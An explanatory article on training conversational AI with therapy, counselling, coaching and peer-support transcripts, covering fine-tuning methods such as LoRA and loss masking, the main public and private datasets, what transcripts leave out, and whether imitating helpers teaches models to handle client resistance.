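# Training conversational AI on coaching and psychotherapy transcripts: effects on handling distress, and risks in the data

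## Counselling conversations and how a model is trained on them

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models, as do many mental health products, and people turn to both with grief, panic, loneliness and thoughts of suicide. Some developers therefore train their models further on transcripts of sessions between a helper (a therapist, counsellor, coach or trained peer) and a client. They hope that a model trained to write as skilled helpers do will respond better to someone in distress than one trained mostly on the open web. How reasonable this hope is depends partly on what the helpers were there to do, and partly on what the model learns from their words during training.

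### Who the helpers are

Psychotherapy treats mental disorders such as depression, along with long-standing difficulties in how a person feels or relates to others. Clients typically have symptoms that interfere with ordinary life. Counselling overlaps with psychotherapy so much that some countries barely distinguish the two titles, but the word more often means shorter work on a particular problem, such as a bereavement or a failing marriage. Rules vary by place, but in the United States therapists and counsellors generally need a set education, supervised practice and a licence before working with clients. Lumia Coaching's *The Difference Between a Therapist and a Life Coach*, a page from a school that trains coaches, contrasts these requirements with coaching, which is largely unregulated.

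Coaching aims at goals more than symptoms. The International Coach Federation, a credentialing body, defines it partly as helping clients "maximize their personal and professional potential" (quoted in Counseling Today, 2008). The typical client is coping well enough and wants a promotion, a new habit or a clearer direction. In organisational coaching, a third party, usually the employer, sponsors the work. Bachkirova and Kemp (2024), in *'AI coaching'*, find no consensus on what coaching is, and note that some professional bodies accept credentials as a proxy for competence. But *Where Life Coaching Ends and Therapy Begins*, an abstract in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, describes a "regulatory vacuum" in which coaches face no requirements for education, training, licensing or supervision.

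Coaching and psychotherapy overlap in the clients they see. Michigan Public (2024) cites an academic estimate that 25% to 50% of people who see a life coach have a mental health condition needing more support than coaching offers, and adds that many coaches lack the training to recognise it. The range is wide, so the estimate is only a rough guide. The profession is aware of the problem, and the International Coach Federation's *Referring a Client to Therapy* (2018) sets out when and how a coach should send a client to a mental health professional.

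Peer support offers listening and companionship and doesn't claim to treat anything. The helper may have lived through something similar, or may be a volunteer with brief training. Volunteers need no clinical licence, yet some of them talk with people in acute danger. Astrin, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe the volunteers of Sahar, a suicide-prevention chat line in Hebrew and Arabic that handles more than 50,000 chats a year. Licensed clinicians train them, and therapists on each shift monitor the conversations. The volunteers marked about 17% of a collection of 30,232 Hebrew chats as showing suicide risk. So a helper's formal qualifications don't reliably indicate how ill or endangered the clients in a transcript are.

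What a helper may say depends on their scope of practice, meaning what they are trained and permitted to do. A remark about changing a dose of medication can be routine for a psychiatrist but outside a coach's scope. A model trained on transcripts from both has no licence to practise as either.

### How many people bring distress to chatbots

In February 2026, one in ten US adults reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Among adults under 30, about one in five sought emotional support from them, according to a companion chart, Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). A RAND Corporation survey reported by The Washington Times (2026) found a similar share among Americans aged 12 to 21, with 19.2%, or roughly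 8.2 million people, seeking mental health advice from chatbots, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Spichak's *How Does That Large Language Model Make You Feel?* cites a higher figure from an October 2025 survey, in which 35% of some 1,800 US adults used AI for mental health more than once a week, but does not explain how the survey chose them, so Pew's number is safer to use.

Most of this use does not involve an emergency. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society converts these percentages to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. OpenAI warns that events this rare are hard to count, because a detector sensitive enough to find them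 also flags people who are in no danger.

### From predicting text to imitating a helper

Developers build a chatbot in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text. The model learns grammar, facts and many styles this way, but is not yet trained to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a pretrained model the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with unrelated web text, whereas a model with further training states the answer in two sentences and stops.

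Developers usually introduce transcripts in the next stage, supervised fine-tuning. They give the model example conversations and train it to reproduce the replies. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the training text changes, as do the parts of it that are scored. Fine-tuning can be quick. *ChatCounselor* (2023) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on about 8,000 counselling examples in under an hour, using eight data-centre graphics processors.

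LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, makes fine-tuning cheaper still. A model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. LoRA freezes each original matrix W₀ and adds a correction built from two thin matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here the rank, r, sets how thin B and A are, and α scales the correction. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. For a matrix with d_out rows and d_in columns, LoRA reduces the number of trainable parameters from d_out × d_in to r(d_out + d_in) (*LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, 2025). With 4,096 rows, 4,096 columns and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 parameters, while full fine-tuning would train almost 16.8 million. Astrin and colleagues used rank 8 to train a model of twelve billion parameters on a single consumer graphics card.

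LoRA can learn less than full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises a test on Llama-2-7B in which LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning. Rank 256 closed the gap when the model was learning to follow instructions, but not when it was absorbing a large body of new text. This suggests that a small LoRA correction is better suited to changing how a model talks than to teaching it clinical knowledge. The same experiments gave rise to the phrase "learn less but forget less" as a description of LoRA, which *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) repeats. Forgetting matters here because developers often start from a model that already has some safety training, and fine-tuning on counselling sessions could weaken it. LoRA does not guarantee against this, since *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* also summarises work that traces forgetting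 to the new directions LoRA adds to the weights.

### Which words count

With full fine-tuning or with LoRA, the developer needs a number that measures how badly the model predicts the transcript, so that training can push it down. That number is the loss:

L = −Σ m_t log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1})

The transcript is a string of tokens x_1, x_2 and so on. The term p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}) is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, given everything before it. Its negative logarithm is near zero when that probability is close to 1, and large when it is close to 0. The mask m_t is 1 for the helper's tokens and 0 for the client's. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) gives the general version for chatbots, with the assistant in the helper's place.

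In an invented exchange, a client writes, "My boss humiliated me again today." The helper answers, "That sounds painful. What happened?" The client replies, "I am quitting tonight," and the helper says, "Good for you." If each word is one token, the client's ten tokens have a mask of 0 and add nothing to the loss, while the helper's eight, five in the first reply and three in the second, have a mask of 1 and count toward it.

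The client's words still matter, because the model reads them before each prediction. It predicts "Good" from all fifteen earlier words. Suppose it gives "Good" a probability of 0.02, then "for" 0.5 and "you" 0.9. With natural logarithms, the three words add 3.91, 0.69 and 0.11 to the loss, 4.71 in all. Nearly all of that comes from "Good", so training has the strongest effect on that prediction. If the probability of "Good" rises to 0.4, the reply's contribution drops to 1.71. But the probabilities of all possible next words must sum to one, so the increase will lower the probability of other words, including "What", the first word of a more careful reply such as "What has made it tonight?"

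Developers mask the client's side so that the model learns to answer clients rather than write their lines. Lambert describes two common ways to handle long sessions. Developers can count every helper turn in one pass, or they can make a separate example for each helper turn, with the conversation so far as context. Astrin and colleagues used the second method to turn 800 Hebrew sessions into 12,100 examples, about fifteen per session. The invented exchange would yield two examples, and the same eight words would count.

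The loss L does not depend on what happened to the client afterwards. If the person in the example resigned that night, the loss on "Good for you" would be the same whether they found better work or could not pay the rent a month later. Training therefore rewards the model for saying what this helper said, whether or not those words helped the client.

A single bad reply among thousands has little effect on the model. The model reliably learns what helpers commonly do, so if most helpers in the data would ask a question at a given moment, it will lean towards asking one. Shared bad habits are therefore more of a concern than individual mistakes. The helpers' habits are also specific to their setting. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) points out that people write to chatbots much more directly than they speak in talk therapy. The messages a model receives in use may therefore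 differ from the client turns in its training data.

A developer can take results into account by choosing which sessions to train on. Astrin and colleagues kept only sessions that scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for effectiveness, but the volunteers rated their own sessions. Training also gives the weakest helper turn in a selected session as much weight as the best.

Developers can also use preference training, in which people compare two or more replies to the same message and pick the better one. In the standard method, a second model learns from these choices to score replies. If two replies score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so a lead of one point means about 73%. The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly. A simpler variant, direct preference optimisation, trains on the comparisons without a separate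 scoring model. Lambert stresses that preference training, unlike supervised fine-tuning, judges whole responses and shows the model what to avoid. A rater who ranks "What has made it tonight?" above "Good for you" adds information that the transcript alone does not contain.

Even so, raters judge the text of a reply, not how the client does over the following month, and they can prefer a reply because it is pleasant to read. Experts also disagree with one another. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable in conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance.

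### Four abilities inside "handling distress well"

Some of that disagreement may arise because a reply can be good in one respect and bad in another. Four abilities are worth separating, since training can improve one and leave another unchanged or worse.

Noticing distress means recognizing that someone may be in trouble, even when the signs are indirect or spread over many messages. OpenAI has trained for this specifically. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that an update improved OpenAI's safe responses in long test conversations by 50% for suicide or self-harm but only 16% for harm to others, so a model that gets better at noticing one kind of danger evidently does not improve equally at noticing others.

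A helpful response gives the person something they can use. Sahar's volunteers learn to reflect feelings back and ask open questions, and they suggest a next step only once the person feels heard. A model can do all of this well and still respond harmfully, for instance by praising a reckless plan, going along with a delusion or announcing a diagnosis. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) therefore scores unsafe medical advice and playing along with paranoia separately from downplaying warning signs. A model can also be too cautious, and *EMPATH* (2026), a test for emotional-support chatbots, includes a score for this.

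The fourth ability is getting the person to human help, whether from a crisis line, a clinician or a friend. Under the criteria in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a chatbot should do more than name a hotline. It should also attend to whatever keeps the person from seeking help, and trying to replace human support counts as a failure.

These abilities are not fully independent. Belli and colleagues, whose test covers only suicide risk, score five similar dimensions and call them "quasi-independent". A model that misses the danger is unlikely to refer anyone to a crisis line, but a model can recognise the danger and still respond badly. The separate scores also seem usable in practice, since clinicians who applied the test's criteria to the same conversations reached an agreement of 0.77 after correction for chance, where 1 would be perfect.

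Transcripts are unlikely to teach all four equally. The helper's turns are full of helpful responses, but they show noticing only indirectly, through what the helper chooses to say next. Holding back often means leaving something unsaid, and the training loss can reflect that only through what the helper said instead. Getting someone to human help may be the rarest in therapy recordings, because the client is already talking to the kind of person a chatbot should send them to.

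## The kinds of counselling and coaching data

Few of the datasets that developers call counselling transcripts record a real client talking to a real helper. In *Roleplaying with Structure*, Vu, Tan and colleagues (2025) attribute the shortage to privacy laws in the United States, Europe and China, which restrict the sharing of clinical conversations, and to the fact that clinics did not routinely record or transcribe sessions. Developers have therefore turned to acted sessions, chats with trained peers, real sessions rewritten by a language model, and sessions made up by a model.

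The model learns to imitate only the helper, so conversations between a real helper and an invented client cause different problems from those between a real client and an invented helper. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces who or what wrote each side in several widely used datasets. The table lists five of these alongside other collections, including the private records of Talkspace, an online therapy company.

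| Dataset | Helper's side | Client's side | Size | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Street films | Therapists and presenters | A client, or nobody | 1,179 transcripts | Spoken explanations of problems and treatments | Pauses |
| AnnoMI (acted) | A person performing | A person performing | 133 sessions | Hesitations, short replies, good and poor technique | A client who needs help |
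| ESConv (peer support) | Trained crowdworkers | People with a personal difficulty | 1,300 chats | Both sides as people typed them | Professional skill |
| Psych8k (reconstructed) | Real helper, rewritten by GPT-4 | Real client, rewritten by GPT-4 | About 8,200 exchanges from 260 recordings | Real problems and advice | The course of the session |
| MentalChat16K (reconstructed part) | Real coach, summarised by a model | Real caregiver, summarised by a model | 6,338 exchanges from 378 transcripts | Real problems and advice | The course of the session and most short replies |
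| PsyDial (reconstructed) | Real counsellor, edited | GPT-4o | 2,382 dialogues | The helper's timing and choice of technique | The client's own words |
| CACTUS (synthetic) | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 31,577 dialogues | A planned use of CBT techniques | Any real conversation |
| PsychEval (synthetic) | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2,798 sessions | Links between one client's sessions | Any real conversation |
| Talkspace's records | Therapists | Clients in treatment | 140 million messages, plus clinical records | Diagnoses, notes and assessments | Access for outsiders |

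### Recorded sessions

Large collections of real sessions exist, but they are often private. Xinling, for example, contains text sessions between professional counsellors and clients on a Chinese online platform. Other developers have seen it only in altered form, through PsyDial.

Public recordings are easier to obtain, but the people in them may not be clients. *AROMA* (2026) describes the HOPE dataset as transcribed counselling sessions from YouTube, and *MentalChat16K* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) puts its size at 12,900 labelled utterances. But therapists cannot ordinarily post clients' sessions online. *CBT-Audio* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gathered 96 recordings of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) from YouTube, and all of them were role plays or case walkthroughs made for teaching. HOPE, too, may contain fewer real clients than its description suggests.

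### Training films and acted sessions

Alexander Street Press publishes films and transcripts for people who study therapy. *Domain-Specific Improvement on Psychotherapy Chatbot Using Assistant* (2024) uses 1,179 transcripts, about 3.1 million words in total, selected from 1,333 of the publisher's English-language videos dating from 1980 to 2023. The videos include both counselling talks and presentations on topics such as addiction. Presentations have no client, so the researchers wrote questions for the speaker's words to answer, first by hand and then with GPT-4. A model trained on these pairs learns to explain depression as an expert would to an audience, which is a different skill from talking with someone who is depressed.

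AnnoMI consists of demonstrations of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for changing a habit such as drinking. Gong and colleagues say that the sessions are performances from educational videos. *AROMA* describes the clients as real, but Gong and colleagues give the more detailed account. Of the 133 sessions, 110 demonstrate good technique and 23 demonstrate poor technique. The contrast helps students learn, but a developer who ignores the quality labels will also train a model on the poor examples.

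Acting protects clients' privacy, and AnnoMI's transcripts keep features of speech that written dialogue usually lacks, such as false starts and one-word replies. In many sessions, though, the topic is a habit and the client does not arrive in acute distress. When Gong and colleagues used a language model to label the emotion in each turn, 64% of AnnoMI's clients started in a negative state, compared with 95% of ESConv's.

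### Peer-support chats and forums

ESConv is one of the few public datasets in which both sides are human and neither is acting. People with a personal difficulty chatted live with crowdworkers trained to explore the problem, then comfort the person, then suggest action. The conversations were in text, so the transcripts contain everything each person could see of the other, and they resemble chatbot conversations more closely than spoken sessions do.

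The supporters in ESConv, however, behave like peers. They talk about their own lives in 11.9% of their turns, compared with 1.2% for the helpers in AnnoMI and PsyDial. Gong and colleagues point out that professional norms discourage this. A chatbot also has no divorce or bereavement to share, so it can imitate such a turn only by inventing one. ESConv is not a record of crises either, since its chats are fairly short and its supporters have no crisis training.

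Forums and question-and-answer sites offer shorter material. CounselChat has about 3,600 questions and answers from online counselling platforms, and PsyQA is a similar dataset in Chinese. A typical entry is one long post with one long answer, so the helper cannot ask questions before answering and the writer cannot correct a misunderstanding. Developers often turn these posts into longer conversations. For a Chinese dataset called SMILE, a language model expanded single exchanges into about 55,000 full dialogues.

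### Reconstructed dialogues

In reconstruction, a model rewrites one or both sides of a real session. The simplest version cuts the session into separate exchanges. Psych8k, the data used to train the ChatCounselor model, began as 260 recordings of real counselling, which GPT-4 rewrote as pairs of one client message and one reply. The pairs presumably keep the clients' problems and much of the advice, but they don't show what came before each exchange or how the client reacted.

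Xu and colleagues did the same with sessions from a clinical trial of problem-solving therapy for people caring for a relative in hospice or palliative care. Each caregiver had up to four visits with a behavioural health coach, in person or by video, and professional transcribers typed up the recordings. For privacy reasons, the team could not send the transcripts to a commercial service, so they ran a small open model, Mistral-7B, on their own computers. The model condensed each page of transcript into one question from the caregiver and one answer from the coach. The researchers dropped exchanges of fewer than 40 words, checked the rest by hand for names and other identifying details, and added 9,775 exchanges generated with GPT-3.5.

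The answers in MentalChat16K average more than 230 words, which would take well over a minute to read aloud. In a real session, a coach would probably have covered the same ground in pieces, with the caregiver responding in between. A question as short as "What has made it tonight?" is unlikely to remain once sessions are turned into answers of this length. A model trained on these answers will therefore tend to give long, complete responses, even if the coaches mostly asked questions and listened.

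PsyDial is built from whole, real sessions from Xinling, with every client turn replaced. GPT-4o wrote the new turns for a client based on a PsyQA post about a similar problem. Expert counsellors removed identifying details from the helper's turns, and a model adjusted the wording to fit the new client. The order and timing of the helper's moves therefore still come from a professional.

PsyDial's weakness is that GPT-4o had access to all of the real counsellor's replies, including later ones, when it wrote the client's lines. If the counsellor's next reply was about guilt, GPT-4o could make the client mention guilt just before it. Real clients do not know what their counsellor will say next, and counsellors sometimes guess wrong. A model trained on PsyDial may have too few examples of counsellors guessing wrong and recovering.

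### Synthetic dialogues

No client or helper takes part in a synthetic dialogue, so developers can produce as many as they can pay for. CACTUS, the largest counselling set in the table, is based on a collection of negative thoughts, each paired with a more balanced version. GPT-3.5 turned each thought into an intake form for an imaginary client, then picked CBT techniques and planned a session leading to the balanced version. GPT-4o wrote both sides of the conversation in one go. A final filter kept about 86% of the dialogues. These had 20 to 35 turns and a GPT-3.5 score of at least 5 out of 6 on items from the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which assessors use to judge how competently a therapist conducts CBT.

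PsychEval starts from 369 case reports in Chinese psychology journals. GPT-5 turned each report into a profile and a treatment plan, then wrote six to ten sessions for the client, with a summary carried over from one to the next. Unlike in single-session datasets, the helper can return to what happened in an earlier session. But GPT-5's instructions fix much of the content. The client must resist at least once when a hard topic comes up and wander off the subject once or twice per session, while the helper must finish with a summary and homework. A model trained on the data will learn these habits as if they were part of therapy, although they came from the people who wrote the instructions.

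Another option is to have two models talk to each other. In SimPsyDial, one copy of GPT-4 plays a client based on a PsyQA post and another plays the counsellor, for a total of 1,000 conversations. Vu and colleagues instead gave both models clinical facts from the anonymised profiles of 2,090 real people, some with major depression and some without, including their answers to standard questionnaires. Seven open models, run on the researchers' own machines, each produced one conversation per profile, typically in about three minutes. The clients' symptoms therefore come from real people, but the models invented all the dialogue. The section "Whether transcripts teach a model about emotional and irrational behaviour" discusses whether such invented clients behave like real ones.

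### Records held by therapy platforms

Therapy companies hold far more real material than any public dataset. In January 2025, Talkspace (2025) told investors that its data bank contained 8 billion words, including 140 million messages between clients and therapists. By comparison, the Alexander Street transcripts contain about 3 million words. Talkspace also listed 6.2 million assessments, 4.3 million psychotherapy notes, 1.4 million treatment goals, 1.2 million diagnoses and 450,000 treatment plans. It stores audio and video messages as well as text, according to Proof News' *Woman’s Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court* (2026).

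In June 2026 Talkspace launched Tee, a chatbot for adults that it describes as a mental health guide. Tee was "built on some 450 million therapy-related pieces of data", including diagnoses, interventions, treatment goals and appointment notes, according to an August 2026 U.S. Chamber of Commerce article based on an interview with Talkspace's chief executive, Jon Cohen. The Chamber also reported that Talkspace used anonymised data from users who had agreed to share it, and that clinicians helped to train and test the model. The section "Privacy and consent of the people in the transcripts" discusses what that agreement involved.

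It is unclear what the 450 million items are, because the items that Talkspace counted individually in 2025, from messages to treatment plans, total only about 160 million. The collection may have grown, or the company may count smaller units, such as each answer on a questionnaire. In its launch announcement, Talkspace (2026) calls Tee a fine-tuned model but does not describe its training data. On an investor call that February, Cohen said that the company had trained and fine-tuned the model on its mental health data (Talkspace, *Q4 2025 Earnings*, 2026). He did not say how much of that data was conversation.

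Tee would have learned different things from messages than from appointment notes. Messages show a therapist speaking to a client, while an appointment note is a therapist's private account of the client, in clinical language. A model trained to write notes could become good at spotting a pattern of symptoms, and Talkspace does use its data to detect risks such as suicide. But the same training could make a chatbot more likely to label the person it is talking to, though Cohen says Tee does not diagnose.

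Platform records have a large advantage over public transcripts because they can connect what a therapist wrote with how the client was doing weeks later. Talkspace reports that 70% of its members improve clinically within 12 weeks, so it evidently measures symptoms more than once. A developer could use such data to favour conversations that preceded an improvement. But a client may have improved because the problem was mild or because something changed at home, and the developer would then wrongly attribute the improvement to what the therapist wrote.

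### How little coaching data there is

Public datasets of personal coaching, in which a coach helps someone with goals or well-being, are hard to find. *VITA* (2023) describes a robot that coaches people in well-being. The researchers needed examples of a human coach leading positive psychology exercises, such as recalling good experiences, but found no such dataset in the literature, so they recorded their own sessions over video calls. The robot learned from these sessions when to ask a follow-up question, summarise or move to a new episode.

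Other datasets with "coach" in the name cover different kinds of work. *DigitalCoach* (2026) contains 72 sessions in which one person helps another use computer software. *ACE* (2024), a negotiation coaching system, draws on 40 practice negotiations between business students over the price of a car. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Communicative Medical Coaching* (2024) includes 3,500 conversations in which a coach corrects how a doctor talks to a patient. All three involve feedback and encouragement, but none shows a coach with a client whose life is going badly.

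There is almost no public data for training a model on ordinary life coaching, including when a coach should send a client to a therapist. The closest substitute is the reconstructed part of MentalChat16K. Its helpers are called behavioural health coaches, but they were delivering a form of therapy in a clinical trial to people with a dying relative.

### What the words leave out

A transcript of a spoken session leaves out the sound. "I'm fine" reads the same whether the client said it flatly or cheerfully, although a therapist would probably respond differently to each. The model is then trained on different replies to the same words, without the tone of voice that explains the difference.

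Hu and colleagues measured part of this loss. They took 1,802 client turns from their 96 recordings and asked ten open models that accept both sound and text to rate the client's distress from 1 (calm) to 5 (overwhelmed). Each model rated each turn from the sound alone, the transcript alone, and both together. Adding the sound to the transcript brought the ratings closer to a reference score in eight of the ten model families, and the improvement was statistically significant in four.

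In one recording, a client rates her anxiety about an imagined situation and says, "That's a nine." From the transcript alone, three of the leading models put her distress at 3 or 4, but she was laughing, and the reference score was 1. When given only the audio of her turn and the preceding text, two of the models gave a 1 and the third gave a 2. Models can also underrate distress from a transcript. Another client says in a hesitant, nearly tearful voice that she cannot be bothered to try any more, and the reference score was 5. Two of the three models gave her a 3 from the transcript and a 4 once they could hear her.

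Most of the gains were small. The most accurate model's average error fell from 0.746 of a point to 0.720, and the largest significant improvement was from 1.133 to 0.987. Three models did significantly better with sound alone than with the transcript, and three others did significantly worse. The reference scores may also favour sound somewhat, because they came from another audio model that the researchers had told to describe the client's tone and pace. As a group, five experts who rated 194 of the clips came within a point of those scores 81% of the time, but they agreed only moderately with one another. Actors, trainees or clinicians played all the clients, so the study is better evidence that the voice adds information than of how much it adds with real clients.

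Transcripts lose silence more completely than tone. A therapist who waits twenty seconds for a client to go on does so deliberately, and it often helps, but an ordinary transcript shows only the client's next sentence. The team that prepared the Alexander Street transcripts deleted pauses as unnecessary. Even if the team had kept them, a text chatbot would have little opportunity to use what it had learned about waiting, because it replies to every message.

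Sessions also depend on events outside the transcript. If a therapist opens with "How did it go with your sister?", the question makes sense because of last week's session, which the transcript doesn't include. A model trained on this line learns that helpers sometimes open by mentioning a relative, and may later generate a question about a sister the user doesn't have. Single-exchange datasets make this worse by also removing the earlier part of the same session. They also omit what the client did between sessions, such as whether they tried an exercise or stopped taking a medication.

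The outcome is usually missing too. Xu and colleagues' caregivers completed a follow-up assessment 40 days after the sessions, but the published dataset has columns only for an instruction, the caregiver's message and the coach's reply. The last lines of a conversation are a poor substitute for that assessment. Gong and colleagues' method for detecting recovery counts gratitude as a sign of it, but clients often thank a helper at the end, and they may do so because they feel better or only to be polite.

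### Whose sessions become data

Every client in a real counselling dataset has already decided to talk to a helper. People who distrust therapists, cannot afford one or do not think anything is wrong are mostly absent, though they may well use a chatbot. A model could therefore learn from clients who are unusually ready to accept help.

Including only people who agree to be recorded narrows the group further. The caregivers in Xu and colleagues' study had volunteered for a clinical trial. Of the 421 who gave details about themselves, 415 were women, and about 88% of those women were white. The researchers note that hospice caregivers and research volunteers tend to fit this pattern, so the sample may represent its setting fairly, but it provides very little evidence of how grieving men talk. The trial was also unfinished, and its 378 transcripts are a small share of the sessions it would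 eventually produce, with 514 caregivers enrolled for four visits each.

People then choose which sessions to publish. Makers of teaching films want clear examples, and most want examples of good counselling. Clinicians who write case reports probably prefer treatments that taught them something, which would favour successes in PsychEval. CACTUS is meant to cover only mild depression and anxiety, and its filter removed dialogues that another model rated as less competent. Sessions in which the helper was confused, the client walked out or nothing improved are therefore probably rarer in the data than in practice.

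Clients who stay in therapy longer also have more influence on training. Unless a developer corrects for it, someone who attends forty sessions has roughly forty times the influence of someone who leaves after one. Those who leave early include people whom the helper upset or failed to understand. A model would benefit from learning what went wrong in their sessions, but they contribute the least text.

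Combining datasets does not necessarily solve these problems, because several of the datasets share a source. Xu and colleagues matched the mix of topics in their synthetic exchanges to CounselChat, so people missing from that site are probably missing from the synthetic clients too. PsyDial and SimPsyDial both take their clients' problems only from PsyQA posts of more than 300 Chinese characters. People who can describe their problems at that length may have little in common with people who send a few words and wait for a reply.

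## Whether transcripts teach a model about emotional and irrational behaviour

One argument for training on transcripts concerns clients who know what would help them and still don't do it. A chatbot can easily give such a client more information, but information is not what the client lacks. The argument that transcripts can supply the missing skill has three premises:

1. People in distress often act against their own stated aims.
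2. Recorded sessions contain this behaviour, together with a skilled helper's reply to it.
3. A model that learns to imitate the replies acquires the skill behind them.

An invented client tells his counsellor that he wants to get out of debt, but he keeps a drawer of unopened letters from his bank. He is ambivalent because he wants to know what he owes and also dreads finding out. Leaving the letters unopened is avoidance, which spares him the dread for another day. The counsellor suggests opening one that evening. "Yeah, maybe," he says. "My brother's coming to stay this weekend." He has resisted the advice without refusing it. A less experienced helper might repeat the suggestion and explain how interest builds up. This counsellor says, "I mentioned the letters and we ended up at your brother's visit. What was it like to hear me bring them up?"

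### Acting against one's own aims

The claim that people behave in emotional and irrational ways is the easiest to accept. *PatientAct* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes a common cycle in which avoidance brings short-term relief, then more isolation, then a worse mood. Virtually all clients also show some resistance, according to *Beyond Compliance* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Counsellors use the word for a client's attempts to avoid or limit what they reveal because talking about it is uncomfortable. A client may go quiet, change the subject or push back openly.

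Coaches see the same thing in people who are doing well. In *Coaching the Creators*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the executive coach Joe Hudson, who coaches research leaders at OpenAI, says that people tell themselves for a decade that they should do something and never do it. He believes that people decide by emotion and that AI lacks this "decision making apparatus". The neuroscience in the interview is loose, and Hudson does not propose training on transcripts. Even if he is right about AI, a helper can recognise how a client makes decisions without making them the same way, just as the counsellor can see that the man is afraid of the letters without sharing his fear.

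"Irrational" is an imprecise word for this behaviour. The man's avoidance defeats his aim of clearing the debt, but it relieves his dread each evening. Sometimes the client is right to refuse. Someone who ignores a suggestion to confront a violent partner may be judging the danger better than the helper. A model that treated every refusal as resistance would handle that person badly.

### How much of this the datasets contain

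Real sessions contain plenty of resistance, but the datasets that developers can obtain contain much less. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ethical limits on sharing and the editing that protects clients' privacy, which together tend to remove difficult reactions. *Eeyore* (Liu, Brie and colleagues, 2025) reports figures consistent with this. The researchers gathered 3,042 conversations involving depression, all written or spoken by people, from Reddit, ESConv, AnnoMI and HOPE. GPT-4o rated the person's resistance to support as high in only 249 and low in 1,945. The researchers had already rebalanced the collection for other traits, so these are not the exact proportions in the sources.

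Synthetic clients are even more compliant. Sabour and colleagues summarise a repeated finding that these clients disclose too readily, accept a helper's reinterpretation of their problem without objection, and resolve it within one session. A synthetic version of the man in debt would probably agree to open a letter when the counsellor suggested it. A likely cause is that developers train general-purpose models to be cooperative, and the models stay cooperative even when playing an uncooperative client.

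Developers can add client resistance to transcripts that lack it. In *Beyond Compliance*, Liu and colleagues started from a large collection of real conversations and used DeepSeek-V3.2 to find places where the counsellor's words were likely to provoke a client. The model then rewrote the client's reply and up to three turns after it. Of the 1,849 resulting sessions, 1,761 contain resistance, with no more than one main episode in each. These sessions provide more examples of resistance for training, but DeepSeek-V3.2 generated that resistance.

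A dataset also needs skilled replies when clients resist, but many helpers in the public data are volunteers, crowdworkers, or actors demonstrating poor technique.

### What imitation passes on

The weakest premise is that a model learns the skill by imitating transcripts. One reason is that pretraining already exposes a model to many examples of people acting against their own goals, in novels, memoirs, advice columns and forum posts, as well as to textbooks that explain the behaviour.

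In *Patient-Ψ*, Wang, Milani and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to read conversations with simulated clients and identify each client's core beliefs, such as being unlovable or helpless. GPT-4 scored 0.80 out of 1, while mental health experts scored 0.77. The researchers attribute GPT-4's score to the knowledge of CBT it gained in pretraining. The test was somewhat easy, because GPT-4 had also played the clients. Still, the result suggests that a general-purpose model can often work out why someone is stuck without being trained on transcripts. It may not habitually use that knowledge in its replies, and transcripts could still teach it to do so.

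Training usually computes the loss only on the helper's words, so the model isn't trained to predict what the client will say, for example that he will respond to a suggestion by talking about his brother. The model can learn that helpers often ask a certain kind of question when a client changes the subject after a suggestion, but it learns about the client only as far as this helps it predict the helper's next words.

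The transcript may not show why the counsellor asked that question. The reason may lie in last week's session or in how the client looked at the floor, and the transcript includes neither. Suppose another client, who has borrowed money from his brother, says the same thing about the weekend. He is talking about the debt, so the counsellor's question would wrongly imply that he is avoiding something. A model can learn to tell the two clients apart if the text contains enough clues and the training data contain enough similar cases. Otherwise it learns a good question without learning when to ask it.

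So the argument holds in a weaker form. Transcripts can teach a model how skilled helpers tend to reply to resistance that is visible in the text. This is useful, particularly if the model would otherwise respond to every problem with a list of tips, but it falls well short of understanding why a particular client is resisting.

### Models that play the client

Some developers build models to play the client, usually so that trainee counsellors can practise. These simulators show what is needed to reproduce a client's behaviour, which is not a goal of ordinary training on helpers' replies.

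Patient-Ψ does this with instructions alone, without training on client turns. Two clinical psychologists wrote 106 descriptions of imaginary clients, covering each client's history, beliefs, automatic thoughts and ways of coping. Summaries of the Alexander Street transcripts inspired the descriptions. GPT-4 then plays one of these clients in one of six conversational styles, such as reserved, upset or prone to going off topic.

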